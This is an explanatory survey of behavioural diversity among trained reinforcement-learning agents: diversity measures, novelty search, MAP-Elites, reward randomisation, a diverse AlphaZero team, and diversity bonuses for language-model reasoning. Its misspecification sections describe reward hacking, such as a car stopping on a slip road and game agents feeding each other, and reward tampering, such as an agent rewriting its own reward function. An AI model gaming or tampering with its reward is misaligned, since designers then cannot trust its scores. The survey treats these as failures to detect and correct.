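# Behavioural diversity among trained agents: exploration, robustness and the detection of misspecified rewards

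## What it means for a set of trained policies to behave differently

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Most methods return only the highest-scoring agent. A smaller body of research aims to train several agents that all score well on the same task while doing different things, a variety that researchers call behavioural diversity. They have claimed many benefits for it, including some protection against a reward that the designer got wrong. Whether those claims hold depends partly on what counts as "different", which is not obvious because two agents can differ in every number stored inside them and still act identically.

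### One reward, one behaviour

An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training sets the network's parameters. Theorists model the task as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The *return* of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

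Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one behaviour, and the mathematics shows why. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there, with early steps weighted more heavily:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

A policy's value is, apart from a constant factor, the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by its share of visits. Value is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure. In a finite task, the possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid, and a linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners correspond exactly to the deterministic policies, which never choose at random. So any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy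 that is deterministic, and once training has found an optimal policy, finding a second does not increase the objective.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that the result requires a fixed reward and an agent that observes the whole state. In their counterexample, a cookie is hidden in one of two jars. A policy that always opens the left jar may never find it, so some randomness helps.

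### Why many policies can score almost the same

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several deterministic policies may reach the best achievable value, although that value is unique. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, draw five such policies on a five-by-five grid, where the agent must travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. Some routes zigzag down the diagonal and others follow an edge. There are 70 shortest routes in all, each with four moves right and four down. The reward is for reaching the corner and does not specify the route. The choice of route can matter a good deal. Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues (2022), in *CAMEO*, describe a textbook problem in which the agent must walk past a cliff. One standard learning algorithm produces a short path along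 the edge and another produces a longer, safer path, and both solve the task.

Exact ties in reward are rare outside toy problems, but near-ties are common. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed might score 100 by crossing a lawn, 97 by following the pavement and 80 by taking the ring road. If ordinary training succeeds, it returns the lawn route, and the designer may never learn that the pavement route scored only three points less.

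To keep such alternatives without admitting bad ones, researchers set a *near-optimality threshold*. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, look for policies that differ as much as possible, subject to

$$J(\pi) \ge \alpha J^{*},$$

where $J^{*}$ is the best score and $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. They mostly use 0.9. For the delivery robot that puts the bar at 90, so the lawn and pavement routes stay in the set and the ring road drops out. At 0.98 only the lawn would survive, and at 0.8 all three routes would. A lower $\alpha$ makes room for more variety and pays for it in score.

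Other work sets the threshold at a fixed distance below the best score, $J(\pi) \ge J^{*} - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10$ the robot's set is the same, but the two forms can give different sets when the rewards change. If the designer added 100 points to every delivery, the routes would keep their ranking but score 200, 197 and 180. The 90 per cent threshold would then be 180, so the ring road would be included. The fraction also fails when scores are negative, as they can be with a penalty of one point per step. If the best score is −8, the threshold is 0.9 × −8 = −7.2, which even the optimal policy does not reach. A distance avoids both problems, but choosing $\varepsilon$ requires deciding how much a point is worth.

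### Parameters, actions and behaviour

Networks with different parameters can behave identically, so comparing parameters is not a reliable way to measure behavioural diversity. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) makes this point when explaining why its measure uses only policy outputs. For example, doubling every weight in a simple network that has no bias terms and picks its highest-scoring output changes none of its choices. Alami Chehboune and colleagues had a similar problem when their first method for sampling good policies kept returning networks whose weights were scaled copies of one another. After a correction, the weights were much less alike, but the researchers did not take this as proof of varied behaviour and plotted which squares 100 of the policies visited.

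Even the full input-output rule can contain differences that never show. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) treats policies as equivalent when they differ only in states that neither can reach. A robot that always crosses the lawn never meets the roundabout on the ring road, so it makes no difference what its network would do there. (It might make a difference on the day somebody fences the lawn, which is one reason to be careful about calling two policies "the same".)

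Policies can also be compared by their actions. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a straightforward method, which is to show both policies the same observations, compare the probabilities they assign to each action, and add up the differences. But many actions have no consequences. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm holding a cup. If the cup does not move, an observer cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping. Fu and colleagues found a more serious case in a simulated football game, where a player standing idle far from the attack can output random actions for the whole match. An action-based measure rates the team as highly diverse for this reason alone, even though its play has not changed. On Fu and colleagues' grid, one such measure rated two nearly identical diagonal routes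 as four times further apart than a diagonal route and an edge route.

In this literature, behavioural diversity mostly means differences in the states that policies visit and the outcomes they produce.

### Three ways of measuring the difference

The oldest approach asks a person to choose a few measurements that matter. A *behaviour descriptor* maps each policy to a short list of numbers, and the difference between two policies is the distance between their lists:

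$$D(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \lVert \mathrm{desc}(\pi_1) - \mathrm{desc}(\pi_2) \rVert .$$

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) mentions patterns of foot contact with the ground, which separate walking from hopping and jumping in a two-legged robot. Quality diversity algorithms, which return the best solution found for each kind of behaviour, usually rely on a list of such measurements, called a descriptor. The list has to be short, because these algorithms divide the space of descriptors into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Differences in anything the list omits are not counted. If the delivery robot's descriptor held only journey time and battery use, crossing the lawn and keeping to the pavement might count as the same behaviour. Adding the share of the journey spent on grass would separate them.

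A second approach avoids hand-picking by comparing occupancy measures, or a summary of them. Attach to each state-action pair a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$, for instance the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and let $\psi^{\pi}$ be the average of those features over everything the policy does. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use the squared distance

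$$D(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \lVert \psi^{\pi_1} - \psi^{\pi_2} \rVert_2^{2}.$$

If each state-action pair has its own feature, $\psi^{\pi}$ is the occupancy measure. With fewer features, $\psi^{\pi}$ loses some detail. For example, a robot that alternates between a left-hand and a right-hand path has the same average position as one that goes down the middle.

Comparisons of full occupancy measures have a different weakness, which is that they can ignore how far apart states are. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions with no overlap. Once two policies share no states, the score cannot rise further, so a second track across the lawn, a metre to the left of the first, could count as just as different as the ring road. Fu and colleagues therefore include the distance between states, roughly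 by pairing off the visits of two policies and averaging the distance between the pairs. On their grid this gives 5.7 for the two similar diagonals and 11.3 for the diagonal and the edge, which agrees with what a person sees. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis do something similar with a kernel, a function that scores nearby states as similar. The kernel's width sets how close states must be to count as nearby.

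The remaining approach trains a classifier to predict, from a single state, which policy produced it. If $d_z(s)$ is the share of time that policy $z$ spends in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is the chance of running policy $z$ in the first place, the ideal classifier's answer follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid s) = \frac{d_z(s)\,p(z)}{\sum_k d_k(s)\,p(k)} .$$

*Diversity is All You Need* gives policy $z$ a bonus of $\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$ for visiting state $s$, using a learned classifier to approximate $p(z \mid s)$. If the three delivery routes are equally likely, the bonus is zero at the depot, because every route begins there and the classifier can only give each one a probability of one in three. Halfway across the lawn, the route is certain and the bonus is $\log 3$, about 1.1.

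A classifier-based reward is highest when the classifier can reliably tell the policies apart, so a small but reliable difference is rewarded as much as a large one. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills need not differ in any meaningful way. To push the policies further apart, they make each one act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. When Zahavy and colleagues tried a classifier-style reward on policies that also had to score well, they got less variety than from rewards that directly penalise correlation between the policies' average features. They suspected that their high-scoring policies were already distinguishable, so the reward could do little to make them more different.

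No measure of diversity is generally accepted. Zahavy and colleagues report that the quality diversity community has no consensus on one, and in their 2021 experiments they judged diversity by watching videos of the results. Whether a set of policies counts as diverse therefore always depends on the measure used. If the measure ignores grass, for example, policies that it rates as diverse may all treat the lawn the same way.

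### When the reward is not what the designer meant

The designer minds if the agent crosses the lawn, but the speed reward does not account for this. The speed reward is a *proxy reward*, the one the agent trains on. The *intended reward* is the objective the designer has in mind, often without writing it down. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the two that changes which policies rank highest. Not every omission has this effect. If the designer would deduct 2 points for a crossing, the lawn route still wins by 98 to 97, so the reward is not misspecified. If the designer would deduct 30, the intended scores are 70 for the lawn, 97 for the pavement and 80 for the ring road, so the route that scores highest on the proxy is the worst of the three.

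*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts mismatches between proxy and intended rewards by cause. A proxy may give the right considerations the wrong weights, measure a concept by the wrong quantity, or measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. The researchers built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks and found that the intended reward fell in five cases. In one, a trained controller drives a car that must merge onto a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of traffic. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, which keeps the main carriageway fast but leaves the car's passengers stuck.

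This is *reward hacking*: scoring high on the proxy in a way that does badly on the intended reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version for pairs of rewards. Two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies exists that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank policies identically or one of them gives every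 policy the same value. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not remove the problem, so a near-optimality threshold does not by itself rule out hackability.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, under which a policy hacks the reward if its intended score is lower than that of a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. The result then depends on the choice of reference. If lawn damage deducts 10 points, the lawn route now scores 90, which counts as hacking if the reference courier takes the pavement but not if the reference courier takes the ring road.

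*Reward tampering* is the special case in which the agent alters the reward process itself or the information that feeds it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes an update of its own, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. They distinguish tampering from gaming a reward, whereas Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a form of hacking and consider the boundary imprecise. The delivery robot games its reward when it crosses the lawn, but it would be tampering if it set back the clock that times its deliveries.

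### What people claim for diversity

Advocates of diverse policies make four claims. Training for variety uncovers strategies, sometimes better ones, that a search for the single best policy misses. A set of policies keeps working when conditions change, so if a fence closes the lawn, the agent can still take the pavement route. Keeping several high-scoring policies protects against a wrong reward, because one of them may do what the designer wanted. Comparing policies that score alike but act differently can also show the designer where the reward is wrong. Comparing the first two routes, for example, would show that the reward includes no penalty for crossing the grass. The opposing view is that improving the reward and training one policy to act cautiously wherever the reward is in doubt is better than training varied policies on a faulty reward.

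## The case from search: varied policies find strategies that one policy misses

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy in small steps, as does an *evolutionary algorithm*, which makes randomly altered copies of its better policies and discards the worse ones. Both can get stuck at a *local optimum*, where every small change to the current behaviour lowers the score, even if a very different behaviour would score far higher. A reward is *deceptive* if following it tends to lead to a local optimum. The argument for varied training is that it keeps policies that score poorly now but are steps towards better ones.

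Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress. They call the intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution "stepping stones", and argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a reward that recognises them.

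A reward can be deceptive even when it is correctly specified. A reward for finishing close to the exit of a maze is highest at the exit, as the designer intends, but training on it can still produce agents that stop in a dead end beside the exit. Experiments on deceptive rewards therefore test whether training can find the highest-scoring behaviour, but not what happens when that behaviour is the wrong one.

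### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley proposed *novelty search*, which rewards policies for behaving unlike earlier ones and leaves progress towards the goal out of the score. The algorithm runs each new policy and records its behaviour descriptor. It then finds the $k$ most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score is the mean distance to these neighbours:

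$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $x$ is the new behaviour and $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour. The policies with the highest scores become the parents of the next round, and any policy that scores above a set threshold enters the archive. The goal matters only for deciding when to stop.

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, its mean distance from the two nearest earlier stopping points. One that reaches 7 metres scores 4.5, the mean of 4 and 5. Similarly, a two-legged robot will at first find new ways of falling over. Once it has used up the easy ones, it can only do something new by staying upright for longer, which is progress towards walking even though nothing rewards walking.

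Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for different behaviours need not be endless, because many policies produce the same behaviour and a robot's body and surroundings limit what it can do. They also used a training method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

Lehman and Stanley's main test used a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the rough direction of the goal. One version of the algorithm scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search used the robot's final position as the descriptor and rewarded it for finishing somewhere new. A control version chose parents at random. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal.

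| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, about a third of the 56,334 needed by the version that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, where the robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random.

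Without the maze's outer walls, novelty search did no better than the closeness score, to within statistical error. A robot could finish somewhere new just by wandering off in a slightly different direction, which taught it nothing about the maze. Novelty search therefore seems to need surroundings in which doing something new requires some skill.

The choice of descriptor also mattered. With distance from the goal as the descriptor, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A dead end and a point on the correct path can be equally far from the goal, so this descriptor might not distinguish a stuck robot from one on the correct path. By contrast, a more detailed descriptor, which recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run instead of once at the end, did not significantly slow the search.

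### Keeping the best policy of each kind

In the maze, a robot has to move competently to finish somewhere new, but in other tasks a solution can be new and useless. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures. When they rewarded only new body shapes, they got a wide range of creatures, none of which could move effectively.

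Their solution, *novelty search with local competition*, adds a score for performance among similar creatures. The algorithm finds each creature's 15 nearest neighbours in height, mass and number of moving joints, and counts how many of them the creature beats on distance travelled. A tall, light creature that beats 12 of its neighbours scores 12, even if every squat creature in the population travels further. The algorithm then favours creatures with a good trade-off between novelty, this local score and a third score for unusual genetic structure.

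Lehman and Stanley compared this with a version in which every creature competed on distance against the whole population. Local competition produced capable movers across more body types, including, in one run, a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and two different four-legged ones. Competition across the whole population produced the fastest creatures. The fastest from local competition were about as fast as those evolved under a reward for distance alone, with no novelty score. So rewarding novelty helped find a better top performer, but spreading the search over many body types reduced that gain.

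Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites, on which much later work on quality diversity builds. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a few measurements for the behaviour descriptor and divides their ranges into cells, which together form a grid.
2. The algorithm generates some random policies, runs them, and puts each one in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two land in the same cell, the higher-scoring one stays.
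3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a randomly altered copy, or mutation, of the policy there.
4. It runs the copy and records its score and its descriptor.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, or holds a policy that scores lower, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time or computing budget runs out.

For the delivery robot, the grid might sort policies by the share of the journey spent on grass and the length of the route. An early policy that follows the pavement and scores 85 gets its own cell, even if the lawn route already scores 100. Later mutations can improve it to 97. An algorithm that kept only the best policy so far would have discarded it at 85.

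A mutated copy of a policy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a policy that is good at one thing can become the ancestor of one that is good at another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and others in which MAP-Elites filled the cells with better solutions than a separate search for each cell did, which fairly directly supports the idea of stepping stones. Mouret and Clune also claim that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than ordinary search, although they described their data as preliminary.

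*Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) later tested the idea on a larger set of 100 generated mazes, each on a six-by-six grid, and ran each method six times per maze. A robot that failed to reach the exit earned more the closer it finished, so it could score well by stopping in a dead end near the exit. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that includes randomness to encourage exploration, solved 16 per cent of the mazes, compared with about 87 per cent for MAP-Elites and up to 94 per cent for a variant that does not sort policies into a grid. This variant limits the number of policies and, when there are too many, deletes the lower-scoring of the two most similar ones. It also shrinks the population at regular intervals.

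Part of the gap comes from keeping good policies once they appear. Feiden and Garcke also tested evolution strategies, which adjust a policy towards whichever random changes worked best. These reached the exit at some point in 60 to 64 per cent of the mazes but returned a working policy in only 18 to 22 per cent, because they did not store the successes. Adding a novelty bonus made only a small difference, so the archive seems to have mattered more than the bonus. The lack of an archive does not explain why soft actor-critic failed, since it ever reached the exit in only 18 per cent of the mazes.

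The usual measure of success in quality diversity, which combines how many kinds of behaviour the archive covers with how well each one scores, did not predict which versions solved the most mazes. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the archive contains a solution. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and random mutation is an inefficient way to improve a large network, so it is unclear how far the results extend to larger systems.

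### Changing the reward to find other strategies

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many altered rewards. They started with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between tracking a stag and catching a hare. Each earns 4 if both track the stag and 1 if both catch hares. If only one tracks the stag, that hunter loses 10 and the other earns 3. The two outcomes in which the hunters make the same choice are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can gain by switching alone.

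Ordinary training rarely finds the better equilibrium, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the other hunter tracks the stag. Tracking the stag pays more than catching a hare only if

$$4\theta-10(1-\theta) > 3\theta+(1-\theta),$$

which means $\theta > 11/12$. If both policies start at random and both begin below 11/12, each one learns to catch hares. The chance of this is $(11/12)^2$, or about 84 per cent, so training reaches the stag equilibrium at most 16 per cent of the time. If the lone stag hunter loses 100 instead of 10, the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

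*Reward randomisation* draws payoffs at random, trains a pair of policies on each altered game, and then tests all the pairs in the original game. In many of the altered games, tracking the stag carries little risk, so the hunters learn it easily. The strategy remains stable in the original game because neither hunter gains by switching alone. Tang and colleagues prove that with $N$ draws from a uniform distribution, the chance of finding the stag equilibrium is at least $1-0.6^N$, however large the loss. Ten draws would therefore succeed at least 99.4 per cent of the time, whereas ten restarts of ordinary training with a loss of 100 would succeed at most about 18 per cent of the time.

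In larger games, the researchers write the reward as a weighted sum of a few events and randomise the weights. In *Monster-Hunt*, two agents on a small grid each earn 5 for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, and lose 2 for meeting the monster alone. The method trains policies on several random weightings, selects the pair that does best under the original weights, and then continues training that pair on the original reward. The method reached a higher payoff than all six alternatives, which included a population of policies trained in parallel on the original reward, two exploration methods, and pretraining with the classifier-based method from *Diversity is All You Need*. The comparison with the parallel population shows that training more policies was not enough, and that they also had to train on different rewards. However, each experiment used only three random seeds.

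The researchers then tested reward randomisation on *Agar.io*, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In the standard version, which penalises players for losing mass, reward randomisation scored 4.3 against 3.8 for the parallel population. Without that penalty, it scored 8.9 against 3.3. Much of this larger gain came from a strategy in which the two players feed each other. One player splits its cell and lets the other eat part of it, and later they swap roles. The eater earns a bonus and the other player is not penalised, so the pair can earn reward from the same mass repeatedly.

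### A team of chess players

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, turned it into a team of ten players that share one neural network. An extra input tells the network which player it is controlling. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also earn a reward for having a different average arrangement of pieces from the player most similar to them:

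$$r_d^{i}(s,a)=\left(1-\left(\frac{\lVert\psi^i-\psi^j\rVert_2}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j).$$

Here $\phi$ gives the features of the board, $\psi^i$ is player $i$'s average of those features, $j$ is the player most similar to $i$, and $\ell_0$ is the target distance between them. If two players are closer than $\ell_0$, the reward pushes them apart, and if they are farther apart, it pulls them back together. At $\ell_0$ the reward is zero, so the players are trained only to win. In total, the team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

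The players developed different styles. They castled at different times, and one favoured a different pawn structure from the rest. Across 3,233 openings, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when it used the same amount of search as in training. With a much larger search, the average fell to 1.65.

The researchers tested the team on puzzles that mislead chess programs. They first checked whether such puzzles were too hard for AlphaZero. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved under 4 per cent of a set based on positions by Roger Penrose. When they let it start practice games from those positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 96 per cent. The network could evidently learn these positions, but ordinary self-play had not led it to them, a gap that varied players might fill.

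To solve a puzzle as a team, every player searches for a move, and a rule then picks one player, mainly by comparing how highly the players rate their own positions. With this rule, the full-sized team solved about 9 per cent more puzzles than player 0 on one set, which enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for chess programs, and between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent more on two others. The team did no better than player 0 on a fourth set and slightly worse on the Penrose positions, though within the margin of error. Zahavy and colleagues also calculated the score of a hypothetical perfect rule that always picks a player who found the solution, if there is one. This rule did better than the practical one on all five sets, so the practical rule often passed over a player who had found the solution.

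In matches against the original AlphaZero, player 0 alone was 29.6 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. Choosing between players with the best practical rule raised the lead to 50.3 points, and a perfect rule would have raised it to 60.3. So about 30 of the 50 points came from player 0 alone, and about 20 came from choosing between players. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that player 0 improved because it trained on more varied games and opponents.

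The other 21 points came from choosing a player for each opening. The researchers chose by each player's average result in the other games from the same opening, out of 500 repeated games against the same opponent. This method is reasonable when it is easy to rehearse, but it does not show that anyone could pick the right player in an unfamiliar situation. For puzzles, the rules that chose a player before it had searched did no better than always using player 0.

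Variety helped more than extra attempts alone. When Zahavy and colleagues compared different players with repeated searches by player 0, the different players solved more puzzles. They also found that a group of three separately trained AlphaZeros solved more puzzles than one of them alone, even without a diversity reward. Random starting points therefore produce some useful variety on their own, although training three programs takes three times as much computation as training one.

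### Language models and the narrowing of answers

A similar loss of variety can occur when developers train language models to solve mathematical problems. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) decides how strongly to push each answer by comparing it with the rest of the group:

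$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers. Five are correct and use algebra, one is correct and uses geometry, and two are wrong. GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so algebra is reinforced five times and geometry only once, although both methods work. Over many rounds, the common method tends to crowd out the rare one. If geometry stops appearing among the samples, the reward can no longer reinforce it or bring it back. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which slows this process. But the reward itself does not favour keeping geometry, since a model that always succeeds with algebra already has the highest possible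 score.

Researchers often look for this narrowing with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a question is independently correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

In a hypothetical test with two questions, a model answers each correctly 10 per cent of the time before training, so its pass@1 is 10 per cent and its pass@32 is about 97 per cent. After training, it answers one question correctly 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other, so its pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and its pass@32 falls to 50 per cent. A single attempt is now much more likely to succeed, but the model no longer finds a solution that it used to find occasionally.

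A high pass@k does not prove that the answers are varied, because a model that solves every question by the same method each time has a pass@32 of 100 per cent. It does not prove that the model can reason its way to the answer either, because random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives a pass@32 of over 99.9 per cent. Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the correct answer among the $k$ attempts, as the perfect rule in the chess study did.

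Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tried to counter the narrowing. They first sorted a model's training answers into more and less varied groups and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the more varied answers scored 1.8 points higher on tests similar to its training material and 2.6 points higher on other tests.

They then built DIVER, a training method that gives a correct answer a bonus for differing from the other answers to the same question. One version of the bonus measures how little the wording overlaps. Another measures the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others, so an answer with four formulas, one unique, scores 0.25. Earlier methods mostly encouraged the model to choose less likely words. Hu and colleagues compare whole answers instead, because changing a few words does not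 necessarily produce a different solution.

Compared with GRPO alone, DIVER raised scores by 3.2 points on tests outside mathematics competitions and similar material. It also improved pass@1 and pass@k on mathematical tests. The largest gain in pass@32 was 6.7 points on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which is equivalent to solving two more of its 30 problems. The improvement in pass@1 is perhaps more important, because it suggests that varied training helped the model even when it had only one attempt.

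It is doubtful that Hu and colleagues' bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, although they also present a proof that it does. By their own derivation, the bonus for a complete answer is proportional to that answer's diversity. Two correct answers that used to tie can now earn different rewards, so a policy that was optimal before may no longer be. Correct answers stay ahead of wrong ones simply because only correct answers receive the bonus.

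### Wider search also finds more exploits

All these studies count a high score as a success, which is fair in a maze or a chess match, where the score reflects what the designer wants. With a misspecified reward, some of the highest-scoring behaviours are reward hacks, and a method that is good at finding unusual ways to score will probably find more of them. The *Agar.io* players that feed each other are a borderline case. Their strategy is a discovery if the designer only wanted a high score, but a hack if the designer wanted them to hunt efficiently. The parallel population that trained on the original reward did not find it.

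A search that keeps many policies can still lose the ones the designer wanted. If the delivery robot's descriptor leaves out grass, MAP-Elites may put the lawn and pavement routes in the same cell and keep only the lawn route, even though the designer wanted the pavement route. Agents can also exploit the diversity bonus, which is why Hu and colleagues added safeguards to DIVER. If the agent can access the reward process, a wider search may also find ways to tamper with it.

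But it is better to find an exploit before deployment than afterwards. A policy may behave well today only because it is too weak to find the hack, like the small networks in the motorway task of Pan and colleagues. A wide search in simulation could reveal the problem while the designer can still correct the reward. In *Agar.io*, a simple correction is to penalise lost mass, as the standard version does, so that one player's gain from the exchange is the other's loss. The search only helps, though, if it runs where exploits can do no harm and if somebody examines the policies closely enough to notice that a high score came from a hack.

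## The case from robustness: keeping several solutions for when conditions change

A policy that scores well in training can fail after a small change in its surroundings. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) illustrates this with a forest that has several paths through it. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may memorise the shortest path and fail if something blocks it. A person who learns their way through the forest also remembers some longer paths and can switch to one of those.

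Designers can also prepare an agent for change by training one policy in many versions of the environment, but they must then guess what will vary. They can instead train an adversary that disturbs the agent, though Kumar and colleagues warn that this can be unstable or make the agent too pessimistic. In their own method, the agent learns several good solutions using only the original environment. When conditions change, it tries each one and keeps whichever works best.

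### From the worst case to a training reward

Let $M$ be the training environment, $S$ the set of changed environments that the agent might meet, and $J_{M'}(\pi)$ the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $M'$. Kumar and colleagues look for the set of policies $\Pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\Pi}\ \min_{M'\in S}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J_{M'}(\pi).$$

The inner maximum represents the assumption that the agent uses the best policy it has for each environment. The minimum over environments is then the agent's worst-case performance, and the outer maximum selects the set of policies with the best worst case.

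Suppose roadworks may close either the delivery robot's lawn route or its pavement route, but never both, and a blocked robot scores 0. A robot that has learned only one of these routes scores 0 if that route is closed. A robot that always takes the ring road scores 80. A robot that has learned both the lawn and pavement routes scores at least 97, provided it can detect which one is open.

This objective is no use for training as it stands, because the agent has no access to the changed environments. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), replaces it with a problem that involves only $M$. At the start of each run, the algorithm draws a label $z$ at random, which tells a shared network which of its policies to follow. The new problem is to maximise

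$$I(\tau;z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_M(\pi_z)\ge J_M^{*}-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } z,$$

where $\tau$ is the full record of a run. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much a run reveals about the label. If all the policies produce the same runs, it is zero. With five equally likely policies whose runs never coincide, it reaches its maximum of $\log 5$, about 1.6.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for whole runs, so SMERL works with single states and uses the classifier bonus from *Diversity is All You Need*. The reward for each step is

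$$r_{\text{SMERL}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+c\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[J_M(\pi_z)\ge J_M^{*}-\varepsilon\right]\bigl(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\bigr).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $q$ is the classifier's estimate, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimate $J_M^{*}$ by first training an ordinary agent and taking its score.

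A policy below the threshold therefore trains on the task alone until its score is high enough to earn the bonus. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, the delivery robot's lawn and pavement policies earn a bonus for differing from each other. A ring-road policy earns none, so training pushes it towards a faster route.

SMERL rewards diversity explicitly, and a worst-case objective alone may not produce it. In their 2021 paper, Zahavy and colleagues studied a similar objective in which an adversary chooses the reward, and showed that a single policy can be enough to solve it. Suppose the features record the share of time a robot spends on the left and right sides of a field. A policy that divides its time equally has average features (0.5, 0.5). If the adversary may choose any reward vector of length 1, the worst one for this policy gives the robot about −0.71 per step on either side. Every other policy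 also scores −0.71 under that reward, so adding policies cannot improve the worst case.

### Which changes the theorem covers

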